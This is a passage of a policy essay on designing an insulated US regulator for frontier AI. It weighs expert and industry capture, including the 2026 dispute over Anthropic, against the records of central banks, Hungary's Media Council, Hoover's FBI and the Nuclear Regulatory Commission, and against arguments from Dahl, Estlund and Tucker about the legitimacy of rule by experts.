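When Congress creates a board, one president normally nominates all of its first members, some for short terms so that later terms are staggered. The president who signs the law could therefore choose the whole board, subject to the Senate's approval and any party-balance rule. Politicians have an incentive to exploit this. Barkow cites research showing that groups that expect to lose power are more likely to entrust their policies to insulated agencies. Hungary's governing party did something similar when it gave its own nominees nine-year terms on the country's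 Media Council.

If presidents can dismiss members over policy, these delays disappear, both for a faction and for the president who comes after it.

### How experts could capture it without meaning to

Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and many of them learned how at the same few companies, universities and nonprofits. A regulator has to hire from this group and ask the rest for advice. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on markets for AI regulation, warns that this overlap can lead to group-think about what the risks are. Even if no one is corrupt, a commissioner may consult five experts who had the same teachers, read the same papers and apply to the same foundation for grants, and mistake their agreement for five independent opinions.

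Specialists' career ties to industry add to the risk of capture. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when, the expert said, few respected specialists were independent of the industry and even fewer would refuse a job in it after leaving government. Another recalled asking a group of academics at an AI ethics conference, all of them very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever had ties to Google's DeepMind, and learning that a large share had.

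The best-known charge of expert capture concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI disaster among its main concerns. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, was funding a programme that placed AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The programme's organiser, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, replied that it did not select fellows for their views about long-term AI risk. Critics saw a network that shared a single donor and set of beliefs. They also noted that Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds the foundation, had invested in Anthropic.

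A year later Paul Winfree, in National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024), attacked the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He objected to the appointment of Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, who had estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover that kills most humans. He also objected that large AI companies were asking Congress to make the institute permanent, which he called "classic regulatory capture".

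The network clearly had influence, but it is much less certain that it captured anything. Technology companies paid for congressional fellows too, and one expert in the 2024 interviews said some government posts could only be filled with outside money. Christiano had stated his beliefs openly, and an institute that could not issue binding rules was poorly placed to protect companies from competition. The policies did not last either. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and the testing center later lost much of its public role.

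That reversal was possible because the center was not insulated from politics. If Christiano and like-minded colleagues had sat on a commission with seven-year terms, most of them would still be there. Supporters would call that protecting expertise from politics, and Winfree would call it entrenchment. Who was right would depend largely on whether the experts had judged the risk correctly, which outsiders find hard to check.

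The usual defences against industry influence can make this worse. If the law requires technical expertise and bars anyone with recent ties to an AI company, the remaining candidates will mainly be academics and nonprofit researchers, many of whom depend on a few foundations or on computing power from the companies. A legislature could widen the pool by paying for independent training and research, and could require applicants to disclose their funders. The Tobin Project's book on preventing capture suggests putting "devil's advocates" inside agencies. In an AI regulator, a devil's advocate could argue for approving a model that everyone else wants to reject, or for rejecting one that everyone else wants to approve.

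### The charges against Anthropic

In August 2026, a dispute over Anthropic combined the charge of capture by a company with the charge of capture by worried experts. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) recounts the dispute. The investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker took this as a sign that Anthropic wanted to decide, together with the government, who could use powerful AI. David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and former White House AI czar, repeated his older charge that Anthropic stirs up fear to get strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open models. He said an AI agency would work like a DMV, the American vehicle-licensing office, with long queues of models waiting for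 approval.

Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called the alleged prediction "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it personally. Baker then thanked another X user for "setting the record straight", but added that serious people in Silicon Valley believed the story because it matched Amodei's public message. A second-hand remark that the company denies is weak evidence, and even if it were accurate, it would not be evidence about any particular rule.

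Amodei answered the charge of capture by describing the rules that Anthropic has supported. Besides California's SB 53, which exempts companies below $500 million, he cited SB 1047, an earlier California bill about which Anthropic was ambivalent. That bill also had an exemption, and he says Anthropic objected that its threshold was too low. In talks with the White House and the government's testing center, the company had asked for stricter tests on the most capable models than on those further behind. It also wanted any agreement to slow AI development to bind only the leaders, so that the others could catch up.

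These details are good evidence against the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups. A company seeking the kind of protection Stigler described would want newcomers to face the tests, and Anthropic has argued for the opposite. The details are weaker evidence when the concern is mid-sized companies. A developer with $600 million in revenue would fall under the same law as Anthropic, which earns roughly a hundred times as much, and compliance would take a far larger share of the smaller company's budget. Tests that become stricter as a model approaches the frontier would also burden a challenger just as it was about to catch up. Thresholds that rise in several steps would reduce the first problem but not the second.

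Kahn sides with Amodei. He notes that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them, even though big chains probably find it easier to comply. The comparison works for modest rules, but less well for a licence that costs many millions of dollars in a market with a handful of leading developers.

Anthropic's critics have interests too. Sacks and Baker are technology investors, and Wei and colleagues doubted that some accusations of capture from people in the industry were sincere, because they served the accusers' own interests. It is also hard to believe that Anthropic had captured the federal government, which boycotted the company in February 2026 and forced its best models offline that June. But a future commission with its own experts might be easier to win over than Trump's cabinet, so the suspicion is a reasonable warning about how to design one.

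### What would tell influence from capture

According to Philip Wallach's review of the Tobin Project's book, its editors complain that people who claim capture rarely try to establish what caused a policy. The editors reserve the word "capture" for regulation that industry has repeatedly and deliberately steered away from the public interest. This will be difficult to show for AI, partly because people disagree about what the public interest requires. The experts in the 2024 interviews named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

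Comparing a regulator's decisions would help detect capture more than counting its meetings with companies. If two models get similar test results, but the one from a well-connected company is approved in a month and the other waits a year, the difference needs explaining. Researchers could also check whether officials who later joined a company had voted in its favor more often than their colleagues did in the same cases. For rules, drafts would be the most useful evidence. A change that follows a private meeting, repeats a company's wording and has no support in the agency's own tests looks like capture. But if the company supplied data that outsiders then confirmed, the same change looks like ordinary persuasion.

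If decisions about similar models changed with the board's majority while the technical evidence stayed the same, that would suggest a faction had captured the regulator, especially if the companies that benefited were donors. One reversal would prove little, because a new majority may honestly weigh risks differently.

One way to test whether experts with a shared belief have captured the regulator is to see whether evidence can change their minds. The regulator could make its staff write down what they expect a model to do before they test it, and publish the results a year or two later. It could also give the same model to evaluators with different funders and backgrounds, without telling them what the first team found. If the commissioners kept predicting disasters that did not happen, or kept clearing models that then caused harm, and never adjusted their standards, outsiders would have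 good reason to suspect this kind of capture.

Nobody can make these comparisons without access to decisions, reasons and test results. The White House's August 2026 framework does not provide that access, because officials declined to publish even the standard they apply.

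## What does the record of other independent bodies show?

No insulated regulator of frontier AI has a track record yet, so the evidence has to come from other fields. Supporters of insulation favor the example of central banks. Hungary's Media Council and J. Edgar Hoover's FBI are closer to what critics fear, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows what a licensing body can do to an industry. Legal protection from dismissal explains less about these bodies than one might expect.

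### Central banks

When governments delegate to solve the commitment problem, they most often delegate to central banks. A government that sets interest rates itself is tempted to cut them before an election and let prices rise afterwards. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 developed countries whose central banks had different degrees of independence. Between 1955 and 1988, inflation averaged about 3 percent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and more than 7 percent in New Zealand, Italy and Spain, which had the least independent. Alesina and Summers found little evidence that political control affected growth or unemployment, so independence appeared to lower inflation with no visible drawback.

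Many governments then changed their laws. The counts below come from the St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation*. The samples for 2003 include more countries than those for the 1980s.

| Legal independence | Advanced economies, 1980s | Advanced economies, 2003 | Emerging and developing economies, 1980s | Emerging and developing economies, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 13 | 8 | 32 | 6 |
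| Moderate | 8 | 5 | 19 | 49 |
| Strong | 0 | 13 | 0 | 15 |

The economist Adam Posen made the main objection in the 1990s. He argued that countries with a strong dislike of inflation, above all in their financial sector, choose independent central banks. That dislike would then explain both the independence and the low inflation, and Germany might have had stable prices even if a minister had set interest rates. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* similarly suggests that the studies may have found only the "proximate reason for low inflation". Sixteen countries were too few to separate these explanations. The paper also questions how researchers turned the wording of laws into numerical scores.

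Garriga and Rodriguez, in *More Effective than We Thought* (2020), studied 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013 and found lower inflation where the law gave the central bank more independence. Other studies find weaker effects or none, and economists have not reached a consensus. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, in *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), offer one explanation for the mixed results, which is that central bank reforms reduced inflation most where the government faced moderate checks on its power. Policy was already fairly sound in countries with strong checks, so reform had little to correct, while rulers who faced very weak checks could ignore the new law.

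That suggests legal insulation has the least effect in the countries that need it most, which is discouraging for anyone who wants an AI regulator to restrain a would-be autocrat. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that government spending tended to rise where reform had brought inflation down, perhaps because politicians who had lost one way of buying support turned to another. A president who lost control over model approvals could likewise turn to defence contracts.

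The bigger difficulty in applying this record to AI is that central banks have a measurable goal. Many aim for inflation of about 2 percent, and a statistics office publishes the result every month. New Zealand's 1989 central bank law protected the bank's governor from daily interference, but the governor could lose the job for missing a public target agreed with the government. No legislature could write the same contract for an AI regulator, because ten years without a disaster could mean that the regulator had prevented one or that it had held back harmless models.

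Central banks have also gained power in emergencies. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG, and by the end of the year the Fed's assets had grown from about $900 billion to more than $2 trillion. In 2020 it bought corporate bonds for the first time and set up lending programmes for mid-sized companies, states and cities. It relied on a clause from the 1930s that allowed emergency lending in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Unelected officials were now deciding which kinds of borrower to rescue, a more political choice than setting an interest rate.

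After the 2008 crisis, Congress barred the Fed from making emergency loans designed for a single failing company and required the Treasury secretary to approve each emergency lending programme. The Fed kept its independence over interest rates but had to share emergency lending, its most political power, with an official who answers to the president. An AI law will probably contain an emergency clause too, and officials may use it in ways its drafters didn't foresee. The Fed's experience is a reason to give that clause different rules from the regulator's everyday work, although a Treasury secretary's approval is a weak safeguard if the president is the one trying to concentrate power.

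### Hungary's Media Council

Hungary's Media Council had most of the insulation from government that supporters of an AI regulator ask for, and it is the clearest case of such insulation helping a ruling party entrench its power. In 2010 Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament and replaced the country's broadcasting regulator. Each parliamentary group had nominated a member of the old body. The new council had five members with nine-year terms, and the law forbade anyone to give them instructions. Nemeth (2025), in *Media Capture Monitoring Report*, lists the grounds for ending a member's term early, which included an unresolved conflict of interest, a prison sentence and six months of failing to do the job, but not disagreeing with the government.

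Fidesz controlled the council through appointments. A parliamentary committee nominated the members, and each party's votes on it matched its share of seats in parliament. According to Index (2019), a Hungarian news site, the committee first had to seek unanimity, but a two-thirds majority was enough if that failed. Such a rule normally forces parties to compromise, but not when one party holds two-thirds of the seats. In 2019 the committee rejected every opposition candidate, and parliament elected four people whom Fidesz had nominated. They included one of its former members of the European Parliament, its former communications director and a former assistant to the speaker.

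The chair mattered even more. The Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights' *Memorandum on freedom of expression and media freedom in Hungary* (2021) describes how the prime minister nominated the head of the wider media authority, whom Hungary's president could refuse only on formal grounds. That person then automatically became the only candidate to chair the council. The chair's term was due to end in 2022, after that year's election, which Fidesz might have lost. The chair resigned in 2021, and Fidesz gave her successor, András Koltay, a nine-year term, which extended the party's hold on the post until 2030.

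The council's decisions reflected its membership. Nemeth cites a finding by the monitoring group Mérték that 75 percent of media tenders between 2018 and 2021 went to radio stations serving Fidesz's interests. The council often decided frequency tenders without debate or opposing votes, and it did not publish its reasons. It also blocked mergers between independent media companies. When pro-government owners combined more than 450 outlets, Orbán exempted the deal from competition law, apparently to avoid review by even a loyal regulator.

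### How Klubrádió lost its frequency

Klubrádió, a commercial radio station critical of Orbán's government, began broadcasting in 1999. In 2014 it signed a seven-year contract for a frequency in Budapest, with an option to renew for five more. The council refused the renewal in September 2020 because the station had twice broken a rule on monthly reports about its programme quotas. The media law automatically ruled out renewal after a repeated infringement, however small. The council then put the frequency out to tender and declared Klubrádió's bid invalid, citing the station's negative net worth and errors in its programme schedule.

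The station challenged the refusal in court, but Hungary's supreme court upheld the council's procedure in September 2021 on the grounds that the law left the council no discretion, according to *Rejection of Klubrádió’s frequency license renewal application ruled unlawful* (Sorbán, 2026). The Constitutional Court rejected a complaint in February 2022. The European Commission then took Hungary to the EU's highest court, which ruled for the Commission on most points on 26 February 2026, more than five years after the refusal.

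According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-92/23* (2026), the automatic ban was disproportionate because it covered purely formal mistakes that the authorities had already punished and Klubrádió had corrected. The tender documents had never mentioned net worth, so the council could not fairly reject a bid over it. The court also found that Hungary had violated freedom of expression, but it could not return the frequency. The station could ask Hungarian courts for a retrial and damages, and in the meantime it could broadcast only online.

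Dwarkesh Patel warned that governments would abuse vague terms in an AI law, but precise rules can be abused too, and Klubrádió lost its licence under one. A rule that strips a company of its licence after two late reports is easy to check and leaves officials no discretion, but it can still destroy a critic if the regulator enforces it only when that suits the government. An AI regulator would need a graduated scale of penalties, and a court would need the power to decide whether a penalty fits the offence. Hungarian courts reviewing the council's decisions lacked that power, as the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights pointed out in 2021, and the council could enforce its fines and suspensions while a case was still going on.

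Delay would harm an AI company more. Klubrádió kept at least some of its audience online for nearly six years, but a developer that could not release a frontier model for even one year might find that its models were no longer worth releasing.

### What happened after Hungary's 2026 election

In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz in a landslide. Reuters' *Hungary's Tisza party submits bill to overhaul public media* (2026) explains that Tisza's constitutional majority allowed it to undo Orbán's reforms. *Comprehensive structural reform of public service broadcasting* (Sorbán, 2026) reports that the new parliament ended the terms of all the council's members through a law in force from 27 June. Koltay lost his post on 1 July, more than four years early.

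Nine-year terms therefore protected Fidesz's appointees only until an opponent won a majority as large as the one that had appointed them. If Tisza had won by less, it would probably have had to govern alongside a hostile regulator for years. The Media Council did what critics of insulation fear, and only an unusually large election victory ended this. Supporters of insulation should also worry, because a future majority could use the same method to dismiss honest members. CPJ, which defends journalists, notes in *Hungary’s initial media reforms are promising but lasting safeguards still needed* (2026) that parliament passed the law without meaningful public consultation. It warns that the opportunity would be wasted if one party's control replaced another's.

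On 22 September parliament elected Gábor Polyák, a media lawyer who had co-written research critical of the old council, as chair for five years. It also elected four members for four years, according to *OGY* (2026), a report by the national news agency MTI. Tisza had nominated three of them and the small opposition party Mi Hazánk the fourth. Parliament rejected the nominees of Fidesz and its ally, the KDNP. *A Mi Hazánk jelöltjét beválasztották a Médiatanácsba* (Benics, 2026) reports that they lost again on 13 October, by 131 votes to 52 and 127 to 53. The speaker told both parties to find new candidates.

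The new council is more open than the old one, since an opposition nominee sits on it and candidates now go through a public call. Its shorter terms also mean that the next parliament will choose most of its members' successors. Yet the largest opposition party had no member on the council as of mid-October. The majority may have objected only to those two nominees, but it can keep rejecting nominees indefinitely.

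The prime minister also still proposes the head of the media authority. ma.hu's *Pont került a végére, ki vezeti a médiahatóságot a következő években* (2026) reports that Polyák received that post too, on Magyar's proposal. According to the Venice Commission's *Hungary*, the commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, had asked Hungary in 2015 to spread these powers out and secure the political neutrality of whoever held both jobs. Polyák may well be neutral, but the method of appointment does not ensure that the next chair will be.

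His handling of Klubrádió is an early test. *Polyák Gábor bocsánatot kért a Klubrádiótól* (Molnár, 2026) reports that in October he apologised to the station on the council's behalf but offered it only the chance to compete in a new tender. András Arató, the chair of the station's board, replied that it should get a frequency outright, because if it lost a fair tender, Hungary would have failed to carry out the court's judgment. Polyák disagreed but promised to study the station's legal arguments. *Három fővárosi rádiós frekvenciát pályáztathat a közeljövőben a médiatanács* (Ancsy, 2026) reports that in November he said the first call could come early in 2027 and the winner could be on air by the middle of that year. Correcting one bad licensing decision could take more than six years, even after a change of government, a ruling from Europe's highest court and an apology.

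An exact repeat of what happened in Hungary is unlikely in the United States. Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, and its voting system can turn about half the vote into two-thirds of the seats. An American party that wanted to create and fill a commission in this way would need the House, the Senate and the presidency at once. But an American company could not turn to a court above its own country's, whereas the European Commission went to one on Klubrádió's behalf.

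### The FBI under J. Edgar Hoover

Hoover had no fixed term and no legal protection from removal. The attorney general appointed him to run what became the FBI in 1924, when he was 29. He ran it for 48 years, under eight presidents, until he died in May 1972. When he approached the compulsory retirement age of 70, President Johnson waived it for him.

The information Hoover held was one of the main things that protected him. He kept sensitive files about politicians and other prominent people in his own office suite, apart from the bureau's central records. He rarely needed to threaten anybody. In early 1962, for example, he let the White House know that the bureau had learned of President Kennedy's contacts with a woman who was also close to a leading gangster. A president who received such a message understood that Hoover knew a secret about him and could keep it. In 1971, Richard Nixon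 thought about forcing Hoover out but worried, in a taped White House conversation, that Hoover might bring the administration down with him. After Hoover's death, his secretary destroyed many of his personal files, so nobody knows exactly what they contained.

The Church Committee, a Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, documented how Hoover's FBI had used its freedom. FBI headquarters had built up more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. Under COINTELPRO, a programme that ran from 1956 to 1971, officials approved 2,370 operations to disrupt or discredit domestic groups, including civil rights organisations. The bureau bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and sent him a recording with an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

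Fear of Hoover's files only partly explains his long tenure. He was also very popular for most of his career, and he was useful to presidents. The committee found that every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Nixon's had accepted political intelligence from the government's agencies, and sometimes asked for it. Johnson, for instance, had the bureau check the names of staff working for his opponent in the 1964 election. This weakens the case that presidential control would keep an agency honest, since these presidents often used the agency's political intelligence themselves.

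Formal oversight did not uncover COINTELPRO either. In March 1971 activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, stole its files and sent copies to newspapers. Hoover ended the programme within weeks, but Congress began its full investigation only after he died.

In 1976 Congress limited future FBI directors to a single ten-year term. The limit mainly prevents another director from staying for half a century, though it is often described as a source of independence because ten years is longer than two presidential terms. It does not protect a director from dismissal. President Clinton fired William Sessions in 1993, and President Trump fired James Comey in 2017. Other reforms of the 1970s probably did more to prevent a repeat of the bureau's earlier abuses, including permanent intelligence committees in both houses of Congress and a 1978 law that required warrants for national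 security wiretaps.

An AI regulator would not have armed agents or the power to tap telephones, and a five-member board would be harder for one person to control. But many people, including politicians and their staff, tell AI models about their health, marriages and legal troubles. If inspectors could read users' conversations in a company's logs, the regulator would have access to far more secrets than Hoover kept in his office, and its head would not need legal protection to stay in the job. The inspections that supporters want to use to catch a company head require only the company's internal records. A statute could bar the regulator from reading customers' conversations without a judge's approval, and could require it to log its own searches for outside auditors to check.

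### The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the nearest American equivalent to a licensing body for frontier models, because nobody in the United States may build or run a commercial nuclear reactor without its permission. Congress created it in 1974 by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. The new agency took over safety regulation in January 1975.

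Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission say it stifled the nuclear industry for nearly half a century because its officials would be blamed for an accident but get no credit for a new plant's clean electricity. They point out that no reactor went from first application to commercial operation under its authority until July 2023, when the third unit of the Vogtle plant in Georgia entered service. The commission allowed dozens of other reactors to start up before then, but their builders had applied to its predecessor.

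The licensing figures suggest a different explanation for the recent past, because companies decided not to build most of the reactors they had permission to build. Between 2012 and 2018 the commission licensed 14 large reactors at eight sites, and by 2024 companies had finished two, both at Vogtle. Those two were finished about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, roughly twice the original estimate. The owners of two more in South Carolina gave up in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Most of the others never got beyond planning, largely because natural gas had become so cheap.

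Regulation played a larger part in the 1970s and 1980s. The rules changed often, particularly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work while paying interest on their loans. But electricity demand was also growing more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates were high, and utilities had cancelled many reactor orders before the accident. Eash-Gates and colleagues, in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), attribute more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour. They found that the cost of a reactor's containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of the increase. These categories overlap somewhat, because a strict regulator can also create work for supervisors.

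NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour on its application for design approval. The commission approved the design in January 2023, about six years after the company applied. Ten months later, NuScale and its customers cancelled their first project, in Idaho, because the expected price of the electricity had risen too far. Although the commission never refused NuScale anything, a small company without rich backers could not have afforded to apply.

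So a licensing body can shape an industry considerably without rejecting many applicants. For AI developers, time would probably matter even more than expense. A reactor design can stay in use for decades, so its developer can tolerate a review of several years, but a frontier model is often out of date within a year. An AI regulator that worked at the nuclear commission's pace would in effect ban every model it reviewed. The nuclear record supports regulation better on safety, since no radiation release from an American nuclear power plant is known to have killed a member of the public. An AI regulator would have a harder job, because a model, unlike a reactor, can be copied or moved abroad overnight.

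The commission's members have staggered terms and removal protection, but on 13 June 2025 the Trump administration dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in a brief email that gave no cause. Hanson was a Democrat whom Trump had first appointed. Three weeks earlier, Trump had ordered the commission to rewrite its rules and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Many supporters of nuclear power wanted faster decisions, and Congress had already passed a bipartisan law in 2024 to speed up licensing. Congress could therefore correct the commission through ordinary legislation, but after the dismissal the remaining members also knew that they could lose their jobs for displeasing the White House.

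### Legal independence and actual independence

Hanson lost his job by email despite having legal protection from removal, while Hoover, who had no such protection, was never removed. By the early 1990s, economists had noticed a similar gap between law and practice in central banking. In developing countries, inflation had little relationship to the wording of central bank laws and a stronger one to how often governors lost their jobs.

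The law professor Zachary Price argues that most independent agencies in the United States had become political long before 2026, when the Supreme Court let presidents dismiss the heads of most agencies but made an exception for the Federal Reserve. He writes in *Legal and Practical Independence after Slaughter and Cook* (Yale Journal on Regulation) that Congress had hoped to lead commissioners towards a stable expert consensus by protecting them from dismissal and balancing the parties. Instead, policy at the agencies that regulate financial markets, communications and labour relations swung back and forth as each president's appointees gained a majority. Increasingly, those appointees had worked for members of Congress and brought its party battles with them.

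Price cites a 2023 study by Neal Devins and David Lewis that found little correlation between an agency's legal protection and its reputation for independence in practice. Attorneys general have never had removal protection, but Price writes that they tried to keep prosecutions free of politics until the current administration. The commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, had that protection under President Biden, but they pursued a progressive agenda with the White House's support.

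However, commissioners can agree with a president without obeying him. Biden chose commissioners who shared his views, and they might have done the same things even if he had told them not to. Removal protection is meant for cases where a president and a commissioner disagree, and Devins and Lewis measured reputations, which may not reveal much about such cases.

Ahlman's *Congress Fails to Fight as Trump Destroys Independence of Regulatory Agencies* describes the case of Mark Meador, a Republican on the Federal Trade Commission who had for years defended enforcing the Robinson-Patman Act, a law against price discrimination that protects small shops. After Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats in 2025, Meador voted to drop a case against Pepsi under that law. Ahlman, who opposes the dismissals, attributes the vote to the threat of being fired. Meador may have had honest doubts about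 the case, and one vote cannot settle the matter, but his change of position is what one would expect if protection from removal had helped commissioners vote independently. It also suggests that even a thoroughly partisan agency can have members who will sometimes vote against their own side, as long as they would not lose their jobs for it.

Price sees the Federal Reserve as the main American agency that is independent both in law and in practice, and he gives much of the credit to its standing among economists and bankers. That standing gives politicians a reason to defend it. When a Trump-appointed prosecutor opened a criminal investigation into the Fed's spending on a building renovation, the Republican senator Thom Tillis held up every nomination to the Fed until the government dropped the case. Price doubts that the Supreme Court would have spared the Fed if "political toadies" had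 been running it.

A new AI agency would start without such a reputation and would have to earn one among AI researchers. These researchers disagree about the risks far more than central bankers disagree about inflation, and many of them work for the companies the agency would regulate. The agency also could not count on a senator from the president's party to defend it in its first dispute.

Price thinks protection from dismissal matters more for an agency's staff than for its leaders. A dismissed commissioner will usually find another good job, and may even be proud of being fired by the other party's president, while an ordinary employee depends on the salary and is easier to frighten. In an AI regulator, those employees would run the tests and record the results. A president who wanted a dangerous model approved could replace the whole commission, but would still have to explain away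 a bad test report if the engineers who wrote it were secure enough in their jobs to leave it unchanged.

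## Which decisions may unelected experts make?

Even a regulator with honest members and an excellent record would still face the objection that people who don't answer to voters have no right to make certain decisions, however well they make them. The objection matters for AI because deciding to block a frontier model involves judging how much danger the public should accept, as well as looking at test results. Political theorists worked out the main arguments in debates about nuclear weapons, voting and central banks.

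### Dahl on nuclear weapons

The American political scientist Robert Dahl tested the idea of rule by experts on the hardest case he could find, the control of nuclear weapons. He did so in a 1985 book, *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*, and in a lecture drawn from it, *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985). He used "guardians" to mean a small group who would rule because of their superior knowledge and character. Plato proposed such rulers in the *Republic*, and Lenin thought a vanguard party should rule because it understood the laws of history.

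The case for guardians is easy to see with nuclear weapons. The subject is among the most complex, most citizens cannot be expected to master it, and a mistake could kill millions. Scientists and officers who spend their careers on it seem to have the necessary knowledge, and a country could also select and train them for good character. Dahl did not think the abuses of authoritarian regimes were enough to refute this argument, since democracy would also fall short if judged as harshly. Supporters of an expert AI commission could make almost the same argument today.

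Dahl replied that guardians would need moral judgement as well as technical knowledge. Nobody can work out from physics whether a country may fire on a city, or when surrender would be better than continuing a war. He saw no reason to think that nuclear planners were especially good at such questions, and suspected that their training might dull their moral sense. The planners also made practical mistakes. The United States put several warheads on each missile although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same, which it did. By the time Dahl was writing, the Pentagon wanted both sides to go back to single warheads.

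Dahl's argument about risk applies most directly to AI. Suppose one strategy carries a 10 percent chance of ever leading to a nuclear war, but that war would kill almost every American. Another carries a 40 percent chance of war, but the war would kill only about a quarter of the population. The expected number of deaths is the same under both, about a tenth of the population. Experts could at best supply the percentages, and Dahl thought even those would be guesses. The percentages do not show whether a small chance of losing the whole country is worse than a large chance of losing a quarter of it, so two well-informed people could choose differently without either making an error.

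An AI regulator would face a similar choice over a model that could speed up medical research but slightly raise the chance of a man-made pandemic. Its members would know more than most people about the size of each effect, but not about which risks are worth taking.

Dahl's guardians would hold power permanently, and the people could recover it only through revolution. An AI commission, by contrast, would hold authority delegated by Congress, which Congress could take back. That is some reassurance, but American laws are hard to repeal, so a commission could keep its powers long after most voters had turned against it.

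### Estlund on knowledge and authority

The philosopher David Estlund's objection would hold even if experts did know which risks were worth taking. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009), he describes an "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of assuming that knowing what should be done gives someone the right to make others do it. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

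Estlund gives another example in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006). If Catholic doctrine were true and knowing the truth gave people a right to rule, Catholics would be entitled to govern everyone else. Few non-Catholics would accept that, and Estlund thinks the same claim is no better when made for economists. He thinks a claim to authority must be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, including mistaken ones, but need not be acceptable to people who are crazy or vicious.

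AI experts would struggle to meet that standard because they disagree so much. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, gives the example of Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize for their work on AI. Bengio and Hinton are convinced that AI threatens humanity's existence, an idea LeCun firmly believes is ridiculous. A reasonable citizen could therefore doubt any commission's claim to know how much danger is tolerable.

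The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed with Estlund, replying in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a better answer than "because there are more of us". Another critic, the philosopher Jason Brennan, thinks experts need not claim a right to rule. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses his view that incompetent people have no right to exercise power over others. This is a good argument against letting an official take a model offline without understanding the evidence, but it does not show that whoever replaces the official may decide how much risk the public should bear.

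Estlund also wants competent decisions. He points out that if only fairness mattered, a coin toss would be as good as an election. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because trials tend to find the truth and reasonable people can accept the procedure. A forensic scientist can tell the jurors whose blood was on the knife but does not vote on the verdict, which suggests a role for experts in a democracy. On this view, an AI commission could have legitimate authority if Congress granted it by law. Its members' knowledge would be a good reason for Congress to do so, but would not give them authority on its own.

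### Tucker's conditions applied to an AI regulator

In *Unelected Power* (Tucker, 2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, calls expertise "necessary but not sufficient" for insulating an agency, because experts can give public advice and let a politician decide. He accepts insulation mainly as an answer to the commitment problem, and only under seven conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints. An AI regulator that could block a release would do badly on most of these conditions.

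1. The legislature can specify the goal. The regulator fails this condition if Congress tells it only to prevent "catastrophic risk", which leaves open how much risk is too much. Tucker criticises similar wording in older laws, such as the instruction to regulate broadcasting for "the public convenience, interest, or necessity". A precise goal would also give presidents less to gain from appointing allies.

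2. Public preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost. The regulator meets only half of this condition. Almost everybody wants to avoid an AI disaster, but people disagree about how much progress to give up for it. In 2026 members of Congress proposed everything from reporting duties to a ban on superintelligence.

3. The government has trouble committing itself to a settled policy. The regulator passes, since politicians will always be tempted to approve a finished model that narrowly fails its tests.

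4. The regulator's tools are likely to work, and outside experts can judge them. It fails for now. Hadfield notes that drug regulators can rely on established methods for clinical trials, while efforts to provoke dangerous behaviour in AI models are largely improvised and change constantly.

5. The agency does not have to make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses, or shift political power. This is the most serious failure. Blocking a model hurts its developer and customers and helps rival companies, and delaying one before an election could help a party.

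6. The legislature can oversee the agency. This is doubtful if the tests are secret. Bank supervisors often cannot publish what they know about a bank until it has failed, which Tucker calls a "trust us" regime.

7. Society can reward officials with enough prestige to keep them loyal to the goal. Central bankers have that prestige, but a new AI agency would start without it.

Failing some of these conditions does not rule out independence, because respected agencies fail some too. Money and Banking finds that the Federal Reserve falls short in its work on financial stability but still considers the Fed's independence justified. The fifth condition is harder to set aside, because Tucker thinks elected politicians should make choices about values and about who wins and loses. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of his book, adds that when Congress gives an agency conflicting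 goals, it only moves the political choice elsewhere.

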